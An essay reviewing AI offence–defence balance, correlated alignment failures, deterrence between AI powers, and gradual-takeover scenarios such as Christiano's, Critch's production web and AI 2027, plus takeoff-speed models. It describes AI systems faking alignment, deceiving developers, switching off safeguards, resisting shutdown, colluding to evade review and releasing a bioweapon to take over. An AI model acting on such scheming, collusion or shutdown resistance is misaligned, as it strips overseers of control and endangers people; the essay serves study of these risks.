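The offence–defence balance compares the resources needed to cause a given harm with those needed to prevent it. A single balance for all of AI would mean little, because the amplification factors depend on what the attacker is trying to do. *You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1* goes too far, however, when it lists as its first misconception the idea that an offence–defence balance exists at all.

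Defenders do best where they can copy a fix. If an AI system finds a flaw in a web browser and writes a patch, the browser's developer can send the patch to every user. Attackers can copy their tools too, but each patch makes some of those tools useless. *The Offense Defense Balance Rarely Changes* argues that huge increases in computing power have left the balance in cybersecurity fairly stable. One reader replied that modern encryption had shifted the balance massively towards defenders, and that people responded by moving much more of the economy online. The share of the internet at risk could therefore look constant even when the balance had changed a lot.

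Patches also protect only those who install them. Barak notes that researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks emerged in 2004, yet many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

Engineered pandemics are much harder to defend against. Immune systems can't be updated remotely like software, and a vaccine takes time to test, manufacture and distribute. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an analysis from July 2025, rates biology as strongly favouring offence at present. An AI attacker might also be immune to its own weapons, because it doesn't need to breathe the air or eat the crops it poisons.

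Barak thought 5,000 biology experts preparing defences would have a good chance against 50 planning attacks. His critic brought up mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made of mirror images of normal molecules, which immune systems might not recognise. The critic thought defenders might need well over 100 times the attackers' expertise, partly because the bacteria could kill most large plants. In terms of the safety condition, the two disagreed about whether *a*/*d* is above 100.

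The number of attempts matters too. If defenders stop 99.9% of attempts to release an engineered virus, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 63%. A single virus could reach everyone, whereas the same failure rate in cybersecurity might mean that one company loses a week of business.

Barak would address this problem by relying more on detection than on refusal. An attacker has to get past an AI system's refusal only once, but has to avoid being noticed by investigators on every suspicious request. With a 1% chance of detection per request, a project that needs 500 requests would escape notice less than 1% of the time. Detection works best against long projects on monitored computers, and much less well against someone running a private copy of a model.

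### Defending everything at once

An attacker can choose where to strike. According to the "single domain theorem" in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an attacker who wins in one domain that is sufficient for takeover doesn't need to win in any other. Suppose there are ten such domains and the defenders divide ten units of compute evenly among them. An attacker can then match the defenders in one domain with a single unit. This example exaggerates the problem because some defences, such as tracking large purchases of computer chips, cover several domains, but a comparison of total compute understates it.

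Defenders must also obey the law. The same analysis compares defensive AI systems to private security companies, police forces, armies and intelligence services, each with its own legal limits. A security company can do little outside its clients' servers, and police can act only after someone has broken a law in their territory. An attacker can steal money and hijack computers anywhere. Acting legally does give defenders some advantages, including public trust and the cooperation of governments.

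For related reasons, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that careful developers could protect everyone from careless ones. In a 2022 essay on defending the world against out-of-control AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which can do most intellectual work at least as well as people), he argued that careful developers are the most likely to make their systems obey laws and wait for human approval, which puts those systems at a disadvantage against one that does neither.

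Removing these limits might defeat the purpose, because a defence strong enough to stop every attacker could itself end the balance of power. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* considers an AI system that guards a home. Another system could cut off the guard's power or destroy its processor with a laser, so to protect the home reliably the guard would have to monitor and control a much larger area, possibly the whole world. Drexler's report also envisages continuous surveillance of physical threats, but by an impartial security service that uses the mildest measures that work.

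### Recipes for ruin

Some technologies might be impossible to defend against. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that at some level of technological development, civilisation will be devastated by default. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, rephrases this as the possibility of a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. Nobody knows of such a recipe, but if one exists, superintelligence would probably find it much sooner than people would.

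Barak rejects Bostrom's hypothesis for two reasons. He expects that as long as aligned superintelligent systems are more powerful than unaligned ones, the aligned systems will discover each dangerous technology first, giving people time to prepare. He also thinks Bostrom underestimated governments, which ordered people to stay at home during Covid.

The recent history of mirror bacteria partly supports Barak's argument. Several scientists who had worked towards mirror life recognised the danger, published a warning and abandoned the work before anyone had built the bacteria. But discovering a danger first helps only if people can stop others from using it or develop a defence. Barak's critic thought confining people to their homes would do little against mirror bacteria and might be harmful.

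Nielsen also argues that aligning each AI system would not be enough, because people can remove the safeguards. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Some people would want that help. The leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, tried to bring about an apocalypse. According to a historian Nielsen quotes, police later found enough sarin nerve gas to kill more than four million people.

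Aum's attacks killed dozens. This fits Barak's view that a large attack takes much more than a supply of poison. The case also worries Nielsen, because the cult had the motive and the material and lacked mainly the kind of competence that AI could supply.

### Whether AI systems would take sides against humans

The balance-of-power argument assumes that the defenders' AI systems are on the defenders' side. A common objection is that AI systems might instead cooperate with one another against everyone else. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that even AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber humans and control more resources, and could then win if they coordinated. Thiessen reports that Yudkowsky often answers hopes about competing AI systems by saying that they will coordinate with each other but not with us.

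Drexler's report takes the opposite view. It proposes thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, such as designing a drug or checking a contract. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services, and no single system would need long-term goals of its own.

Drexler argues that people can prevent collusion among such systems by giving them different abilities, knowledge and roles. Some compete to propose solutions, and others compete to find flaws in them. The critics keep no memory of earlier rounds, so they can't return favours. If 20 systems independently review a dangerous plan and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 88%. If all 20 are copies that always make the same decision, the chance is 10%.

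In a review of his predictions, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler found that large language models both helped and hurt his case. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single general model could translate, summarise and write code. Developers can still give copies of it different roles through further training and instructions, and need not let them communicate or remember. But language models also suggested that general-purpose agents were easier to build than he had thought, and he expected that people would probably build them, though he saw no good reason to. Developers can choose whether to meet his conditions, and a company selling an assistant that remembers its customers and negotiates with other assistants has already dropped the limits on memory and communication.

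AI systems may also find it difficult to cooperate in secret. An AI system that emails another to propose a rebellion can't be sure that the recipient isn't a human pretending to be an AI. One critic of takeover stories argued that most methods AI systems could use to build trust in one another would also help people oversee them. The argument is weaker for copies of one model, which may be able to predict each other's choices without communicating.

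### Failing together without a conspiracy

AI systems can fail at the same time without communicating. In a correlated failure, for example, ten banks that use the same model to detect fraud might all miss the same fraud.

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the first advanced AI systems would probably be very similar in how well aligned they were. Training a model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use copies of an existing one. Those that train their own, such as a rival government, will probably imitate a method that has already worked instead of risking an expensive failure. Developers will also use each generation of AI to help build the next, which may pass faults from one generation to another. Hubinger pointed out that this could happen in a gradual takeoff with many competing organisations. He thought it unlikely that aligned and misaligned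 systems would exist side by side, so if some systems were misaligned, there would probably be no aligned ones to defend against them.

A researcher who replied to Hubinger doubted that similar algorithms would produce similar alignment, because companies would train their systems further for very different tasks. The researcher also pointed out that humans are structurally very similar and still fail to cooperate. Even identical systems could fight if each wanted resources for itself. Such conflict would make an AI conspiracy less likely, but it wouldn't protect people if every side was indifferent to them.

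Suppose ten companies each control a tenth of the world's AI, and each has a 10% chance of producing misaligned systems. On average, one company will do so. How that risk is spread depends on how correlated the companies' failures are.

| | No company's systems misaligned | One to four companies' | Five or more companies' |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent failures** | 35% | 65% | 0.2% |
| **Perfectly correlated failures** | 90% | 0% | 10% |

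With the same number of competing companies, the outcome depends on how correlated their failures are. If failures are independent, some company will probably lose control of its systems, but the other companies can nearly always outmatch those systems. Perfectly correlated failures mean that either nothing goes wrong or every system is misaligned at once.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine a similar problem among alignment techniques. Suppose a developer uses ten techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, and disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is still 10%, so the other nine techniques add nothing. Even a shared weakness with a 1% chance of defeating all ten techniques raises the chance of disaster to at least 1%, 100 million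 times the figure for independent failures.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The techniques that are easiest to use with present methods share the most failure conditions. They include training a model on human ratings, training it on another AI system's ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. All three can fail under five of the conditions, for example if models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, or if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. Training on AI ratings and training under a weaker supervisor can also fail if ability jumps suddenly, because the older system giving feedback may be too weak to judge the new one. Gradual progress would make this last kind of failure less likely.

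Combining different kinds of technique looks more promising. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. This could expose deception, but the debaters could collude. Representation engineering looks for patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty, then changes those patterns. Collusion is not a problem for this technique, but a model that learned deception early might evade it. Together, the two techniques cover all but one of the seven conditions, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general model.

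Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it concerns layers of protection around AI systems, not rivalry between companies. But if competition pushes companies towards the same cheap techniques, their systems will be more likely to fail in the same circumstances. The second premise of the continuum view could then be a reason to doubt the third.

### Deterrence between AI powers

Governments might keep each other in check through deterrence rather than defence. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly, then through open cyberattacks, and would bomb data centres only as a last resort. No state would make the attempt because each would expect this response.

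In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider deterrence a promising alternative to a race, because each side would slow the other down. But they doubt it could halt progress permanently. As algorithms and chips improve, a given level of capability takes less hardware, and a project small enough to hide is difficult to sabotage. They also warn that deterrence could lead to military escalation.

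Gradual progress helps this kind of deterrence by giving rivals time to notice a growing lead and respond before it becomes decisive. But it also leaves them no obvious moment to strike, because each new model is only slightly better than the last. A government may attack early and start a war over a project that would never have given its rival control, or it may wait until it can no longer attack.

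Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain that such judgements could go badly wrong because AI power is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of AI ability are often inaccurate. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had compromised its weapons, so both sides could expect to win. A state might also fear that its rival's AI would soon locate its nuclear submarines or build a missile defence with no gaps. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. But Rendall and colleagues point out that an unjustified fear of a first strike can still make a government quicker to use its own weapons.

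A balance of power therefore limits how far any one actor can extend its power, but not how much damage the rival powers can do to each other. An isolated AI system that attacked everyone might lose quickly, but two coalitions with similar resources could fight for years, using the weapons they had built to deter each other.

Deterrence would also make shared failures more dangerous. Suppose a common flaw causes American and Chinese AI systems to shut down power grids in both countries on the same morning. If each government has spent years preparing to sabotage the other's AI and expecting the same in return, each will probably suspect an attack and may retaliate before its engineers find the fault.

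## Scenarios that begin gradually and end terminally

Several writers accept that AI will improve gradually and that many systems will compete, but describe futures that end in extinction or a permanent loss of control. In most of their scenarios, the years before the catastrophe look much as the continuum view predicts.

### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. On the accumulative hypothesis, less severe disruptions wear down society's resilience over a long period, until a further shock triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh argues against making suddenness part of the definition,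 as the philosopher Toby Ord did when he wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

The harms that accumulate are usual topics in AI ethics, such as misinformation, surveillance and unfair automated decisions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the main scenario, in which AI assistants manipulate people, cyberattacks and biological threats multiply, trust declines, the economy becomes unstable and governments violate rights. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with.

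Kasirzadeh draws both hypotheses as curves of severity over time. One rises quickly and the other slowly, but both eventually cross the line that marks an existential catastrophe. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, also treat the distinction as one of speed.

Small harms could accumulate until a once-survivable crisis becomes terminal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that society's resilience starts at 100. AI-related disruptions remove 10 points a year, people restore 4, and any shock larger than the remaining resilience causes irreversible collapse. Society could survive a financial crisis of size 50 during the first eight years, but after nine years resilience is down to 46 and the same crisis would be terminal.

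The result depends heavily on repair. If people instead restore a quarter of the missing resilience every year, resilience levels off at 60, and a crisis of size 50 never becomes terminal. If the yearly damage then rises from 10 to 15, resilience levels off at 40 and the crisis is terminal again. Nobody knows the real values, and Kasirzadeh leaves locating the threshold to other work.

### Going out with a whimper

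Christiano described two terminal endings to a gradual takeoff in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In the one he calls "going out with a whimper", power accumulates in AI systems that developers have trained to pursue measurable goals. Reported crime is easier to measure than crime, so a police system learns to suppress complaints. Companies raise their profits by manipulating customers. Investors in these companies try to use the money to change the world, but their AI advisers only persuade them that they are having an effect.

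For a while people notice such problems and fix them. Then the fixes become too complicated for people to devise, so people leave this to AI systems trained in the same way. Christiano thinks people may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they really are getting richer and the damage resembles ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

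In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano explained why people could not simply reverse course later. Once they had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, those workers would collectively be much more powerful than humans. AI systems that opposed the reversal would then be doing almost everything in the world.

People lose any real ability to influence the future, but they may not die. The researchers who classified seven stories of AI takeover gave about even odds of extinction in this scenario. They reasoned that the AI systems are trying to make the world look good on a large set of detailed measures, and it might be too hard to kill everyone without the deaths showing up in those measures.

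The slow phase could also be short. In a later discussion, Christiano agreed that an openly military takeover would probably follow, perhaps after about a year, because AI would be advancing so fast by then. He had concentrated on the slow phase because he thought it was people's last chance to do anything about the problem.

### Going out with a bang

Christiano's other ending begins in the same world, but some of the AI systems have learned to seek influence for its own sake. Developers train many systems and keep the ones that perform well, and an influence-seeking system performs well because that gets it deployed. Tests for good behaviour may not remove it, since passing them is the best way to gain more influence.

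Some systems fail early. An automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists attempts to shut it down. Meanwhile, society becomes more dependent on automation, until it could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. The systems then have more to gain from controlling what comes after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate.

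Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few systems malfunction in response to the shock and make it worse. Other systems then face situations unlike any in their training and fail too, while frightened people make mistakes that add to the damage. Afterwards, the world is full of powerful influence-seeking systems that nobody can remove. In a quieter version, generals one day give an order and it isn't carried out.

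One reader objected that the most influential systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so have a reason to police one another. This seems right for a system that expects to keep its position, but much less convincing for one that expects its developer to replace it next year.

Christiano also writes that if people become good at stopping small failures early, they may get no medium-sized disasters to warn them of larger ones. The researchers who classified the takeover stories add that quick repairs might be enough to keep AI safe, in which case competent governments and companies would prevent the catastrophe. But if the repairs only hide the problem, competent responses postpone the failure until AI systems are more powerful, while clumsier ones lead to a series of growing disasters that might at least persuade governments to stop. A long period without serious accidents could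 therefore mean either that AI is safe or that people are good at fixing its visible faults.

### An economy that stops needing people

The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote several stories in 2021 in which nobody in particular is to blame for the outcome. In the first story of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, companies buy software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another. Eventually they form a "production web" that can run without outside help.

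Each company tries to maximise production in its industry. People get cheap goods, and the workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. Competition law is little help because it is designed to prevent harm to consumers, who seem to be doing well. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans die out.

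Critch varies the details to show how little they matter. In another version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate themselves and regulators demand more reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster. Governments that want to shut the web down would have to fight a civil war against the companies and the people who rely on them. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler rejoins them. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI would likewise leave the competitive pressure in place. Barak hopes that rival systems will contain a dangerous one, but in this story competition between rivals keeps everyone moving towards disaster.

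The weak point in this scenario is the shareholders' behavior. One critic asked where a fully automated company aligned with its owners would use its resources against their interests. The owners need oxygen too. They could still be harmed if each company expected the others to keep polluting, but they would have years to see the danger and ask governments for a common limit. A commenter on Critch's stories argued that the slow versions therefore require a worse failure of coordination than the fast ones. On this view, gradual progress reduces the risk of a multipolar catastrophe, but by less than it reduces the risk from a single runaway system.

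### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains more fully how people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. People have explicit control over institutions through voting and consumer choice. They also have influence because institutions cannot function without them, and AI could remove that dependence in three areas.

- **The economy.** Companies need workers, so workers earn money and have some bargaining power. AI replaces their labour first and then takes over more of the decisions about what to produce and buy.
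- **Culture.** AI systems produce more and more of what people read, watch and believe. In the past, a group whose beliefs made its members unproductive tended to lose out to others. Once production no longer depends on people, beliefs that are bad for them can spread more easily.
- **The state.** Governments depend on their citizens for taxes, administration and soldiers. If AI supplies all of these, a government can be highly effective while having little reason to listen to anyone.

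Losing human influence in one area leads to losses in the others. For example, economic power buys political influence, and cultural changes affect what voters will accept. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, which would make it an existential catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, goes further and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long.

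In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson disputes the economic step in the argument for gradual disempowerment. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital. Suppose 60% of income now goes to workers and 40% to owners. If unpaid AI systems replace every worker, all income goes to the human owners, so humanity's share remains 100%, but people without capital receive nothing. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among cheap copies might keep those wages low, and governments could tax them heavily.

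Davidson makes a similar point about the state. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If alignment were solved, these people would have honest, superintelligent advisers to warn them that they were about to lose control, and their group would be small enough to reach an agreement. He therefore expects extreme concentration of power among humans. He guesses that this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times as likely as everybody losing power even though alignment has been solved.

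A world run by a few dozen people is hard to place on a scale of outcomes. Humanity as a whole would be only partially disempowered, but nearly every individual would have lost all influence.

Davidson also doubts that AI systems could stay moderately misaligned for long. He argues that developers would set millions of them to work on alignment. Systems aligned well enough to make real progress would produce better-aligned successors, while some of those too badly aligned to help might sabotage the work and seek power. This would leave two stable outcomes with little between them, which is close to the all-or-nothing view. Yet he found the best case he could construct for gradual disempowerment more convincing than he had expected. In his version, people prefer AI systems that flatter them and that play down the long-term danger. The minority who insist on honest advice use AI less, start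 fewer companies and lose influence.

### Resistance, panic and a first strike

Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. In these scenarios, societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which would be very unusual. Opposition corresponds to the repair in the resilience example that grows with the damage, and it can be enough to prevent the collapse.

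But Jedlička does not expect opposition to make the transition smooth. People respond to what they believe is happening, so a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people's expectation of superintelligence, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

Fear plays a similar part in a scenario by Barak, who had earlier made a much more hopeful case for a balance of power. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he guesses that if AI turns out very badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of individually survivable problems. In his scenario, the public blames AI for job losses and turns against it, so companies build fewer data centres and save their scarce computing power for the richest customers. Terrorists use AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic damage,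 and the US government panics and stops the general release of new models.

Only AI companies and national security agencies now have access to the strongest systems. A few of these systems act in the outside world without permission, which feeds rumours about how powerful they have become. China abandons open models and starts a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and gives in to the temptation to strike first.

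Barak's account stops there, so it doesn't establish how bad the outcome would be. He compares it to the First World War, which became a four-year global conflict that no participant intended. That war killed millions but didn't end civilisation. A war between AI powers might be limited in the same way, or it might involve every nuclear weapon they have. Barak thinks a good future is more likely than not.

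Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, describes similar tensions in *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) and explicitly assumes both premises of the continuum view. In his scenario, at least three companies are within six months of one another, and progress from AI that can do most knowledge work to superintelligence takes six months to three years. Accidents are common, and some kill people. Developers regularly catch their systems trying to deceive them or to switch off safeguards.

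None of this stops anyone, because the benefits of each system clearly outweigh its harms. Hobbhahn thinks people who make this argument are right about the early systems. Their mistake is to treat each accident as evidence only about the present system, when it is also evidence about the next one. As superintelligence approaches, five dangers grow at once: a war, an engineered pandemic or similar attack, a seizure of power by a company, a seizure of power by a country, and a takeover by misaligned AI. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 41%. Nobody would know which to prepare for, and Hobbhahn expects whichever comes first to be irreversible. He presents this as his median scenario for a catastrophe, not for the future as a whole.

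### A deal between rival AI systems

A balance of power can also last until the end without protecting anyone. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 2025) follows a fictional American company whose AI systems help build their successors. In the "race" ending, a misaligned system called Agent-4 makes sure that the next system serves Agent-4's aims. China also has a misaligned superintelligence, and both countries fill their armed forces with AI-designed weapons.

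In 2029 the two governments use their AI systems to negotiate an apparent peace agreement, which is really a bargain between the systems to hand over to a successor, Consensus-1, that combines their goals. Robots and factories spread quickly, and people live comfortably among them for a short time. When the robot economy runs out of space in 2030, Consensus-1 releases a biological weapon that kills nearly everyone. By then it controls the factories and the weapons, so nobody can resist. The rival systems could strike their bargain without having cooperated from the start, because they preferred dividing the world to fighting over it and humans had nothing that either needed.

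In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, challenged the last step of AI 2027. He argued that the scenario gives the attacker extraordinary technology but leaves defenders much as they are today. If defenders also have advanced AI, a biological attack is far from certain to kill everyone. His objection is strong if people still have AI systems they can trust. In the race ending they have none, because the leading systems on both sides of the race are misaligned, and the defences would have had to be in place before anyone discovered the misalignment.

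Barak finds the story much more realistic than the one about Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability. He still considers it less likely than he once might have. Current models cut corners and break rules, but their failures usually relate to the task they were given, and he sees little sign of models secretly pursuing unrelated long-term aims. He accepts that this could change as they improve.

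*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, changes the starting point by giving the leading American company two competitors that are only a month behind.

### Comparing the scenarios

Researchers classified the takeover stories by three variables: whether AI capability jumps suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems have. They concluded that the further those goals are from what people want, the earlier control is lost for good. A system that has to keep reported life satisfaction high needs great skill to take over without lowering it. A system whose goals don't depend on appearances needs only enough skill to take over, so it can do so earlier.

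The researchers covered the first four scenarios in the table below. The other rows apply their variables to scenarios they did not classify.

| Scenario | Speed | Number of systems | Alignment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sudden superintelligence, for comparison | Sudden jump | One | Badly chosen or accidental goals | Usually extinction |
| Whimper (*What failure looks like*) | Gradual | Many | Systems pursue measurable targets | Humans lose most influence, with about even odds of extinction |
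| Bang (*What failure looks like*) | Gradual, then a sudden cascade of failures | Many | Systems seek influence | Widespread destruction and permanent loss of control |
| Production web | Gradual | Many | Systems maximise production | Extinction |
| Accumulative collapse (Kasirzadeh) | Gradual, then a triggering shock | Many, not necessarily superintelligent | Varied faults and misuse | Irreversible collapse |
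| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Gradual | Many | No system needs to seek power | Permanent disempowerment, possibly extinction |
| Hot mess | Gradual, with rapid social change | Many, under rival governments | Imperfect, but not necessarily hostile | A first strike of unstated severity |
| *Catastrophe through Chaos* | Six months to three years | Several close competitors | Good enough to use, not reliable | Irreversible, but the form is left open |
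| Race ending of *AI 2027* | Fast, in steps | Two, which then merge their aims | Deceptive and misaligned | Nearly everyone dies |

Eight of the nine scenarios have no sudden jump in capability, and at least six of those eight end terminally. This shows that small disasters do not follow automatically from gradual progress and competition. It does not show how often small disasters would follow, because the writers were trying to describe catastrophes.

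Writers also choose where to end a scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next and "weren't trying to reach any particular ending", but it has two endings, which depend on a committee's vote. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes for caution, the company shuts down Agent-4 and builds more transparent systems, and people settle the solar system. By one reader's account, the treaty in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* limits two AI systems to 25% and 50% of the resources in space and leaves the rest to companies and markets that serve humans. In a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, major incidents remain rare as AI becomes more capable.

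Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less likely to happen exactly as written. If a story has seven steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a 21% chance of happening. Christiano acknowledges that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", and the same is true of any precise vision of a good future. But many unlikely scenarios can lead to the same outcome. If ten mutually exclusive routes to permanent disempowerment each had a 3% chance, disempowerment would have a 30% chance, even though each route is improbable on its own.

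## Models of how a small lead becomes dominance

Gradual progress might not keep power evenly divided. Christiano's calculations about a billion-dollar AI project suggested that it is hard to get far ahead in small steps while everyone else is improving too. But if AI speeds up AI research, a company a few months ahead could do several years' worth of research before its rivals reach the same point. Models of this process give different results on whether a small lead would become decisive, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about what would speed up and for whom.

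### Thirty years ahead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo accepted for the sake of argument that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that one AI project would be able to take over the world if it chose to.

He began with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that Germany in 1939 would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. A 30-year lead would therefore have been enough to conquer the world on several occasions, but no country ever had one, because a few leading powers always kept each other in check. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years.

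Kokotajlo argued that a project could get that far ahead by using everyone else's published research while keeping its own discoveries secret. It would not need to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but secrets are easier to keep in a laboratory than in a whole economy. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union did not build a bomb until four years after the United States.

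A few months later, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed". He still believed that a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage, but now thought a strong automatic force works against this when many projects share in the progress.

Simple arithmetic shows how such a force could work. Suppose a project produces a share *f* of the world's innovations and keeps them secret for *T* years, while research everywhere runs *S* times faster than before. Its lead over projects that rely on public research, in years of progress at the old pace, is

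*f* × *S* × *T*.

If a project produces 10% of the world's innovations and research speeds up tenfold, three years of secrecy give it a lead of only three years. To get 30 years ahead in that time, the project would have to produce all of the world's innovations, or research would have to run 100 times faster. Its lead over a rival that also keeps secrets would be smaller. This calculation assumes that the project's share stays constant, but the share could grow if the project's discoveries help it make further discoveries.

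### What six months would be worth

Suppose two AI companies progress at the same pace, with one six months ahead. The leader then develops AI that makes its research ten times faster. In the six months before its rival reaches the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 0.5 × 10 = 5 years at the old pace.

If the leader's research, its rival's research and the rest of society all speed up tenfold on the same day, the leader is still ahead by half a year of progress at the old pace, which its rival can cover in 18 days. People can do as much spying, building and negotiating in those 18 days as they now do in six months, so the lead gives no more advantage than before.

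The real world would probably fall between these cases, because some activities would speed up much more than others. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect software research to speed up first, because AI systems can run tests on a computer and quickly see what works. Chip factories and data centres take years to build. Vaccines would still need manufacturing and distribution, so defences against engineered viruses would speed up less than cybersecurity. Laws and treaties would still need human agreement.

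Spying is harder to predict. Kokotajlo thought it would become only slightly more common, because companies would still be made up of people using much the same computer networks. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each month of stealing the leader's best model. The leader then has a 74% chance of keeping its secret for six months, but only a 5% chance of keeping it for five years. A company that fits five years of research into six months is therefore much more likely to keep the results secret than one that takes the full five years. If AI made spying ten times as effective, the protection from working faster would disappear.

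### Davidson's model of a three-year takeoff

In 2023 Davidson published a detailed model of takeoff, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. The model's main quantity is

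effective compute = software quality × computing power per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run.

Davidson guessed that the second kind of AI would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first, though he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. In a simple calculation, human investment alone would raise effective compute about threefold each year and close the gap in eight years. A more careful calculation, which included extra bottlenecks, estimated twelve years.

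Then he added a feedback loop. AI that can do some research tasks speeds up progress in software and chips, which leads to AI that can do more of them. AI also makes the economy grow, so there is more money for training. The loop shortened his best-guess case to about five years. When he ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 10 months to 12.5 years. He expected superintelligence less than a year after that.

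Alexander tried different settings in the online version and described the results on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He found it hard to stop research from accelerating. The acceleration did stop if extra researchers hardly helped, if tasks that AI couldn't do held up everything else, or if he chose the model's conservative settings.

Davidson's model covers only the largest training run in the world, so it doesn't include rivals, but it gives a rough idea of how the length of a takeoff affects the value of a lead. If effective compute grows 10,000-fold at a steady rate over three years, a company six months ahead has about five times as much as its rival. If the same growth takes 10 months, it has about 300 times as much, and if it takes 12.5 years, 1.4 times. In the model, fast takeoffs tend to require less total growth in effective compute, which would make the difference between fast and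 slow takeoffs less extreme.

Some of his forecasts now look far too slow. He expected investors to recognize AI's importance in about 2034 and AI to match people at all cognitive tasks in about 2043. By August 2026, according to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. The model also leaves out training data and deployment delays, and assumes AI improves by scaling up existing methods.

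### When research speeds itself up

Later models leave out investors and chip factories. They assume that AI systems take over AI research while the supply of computers stays the same, so progress comes only from better software. This progress could be very fast, because a company can put an improved program to work almost immediately. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computers could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if AI systems with expert research skills cost no more to run than today's systems.

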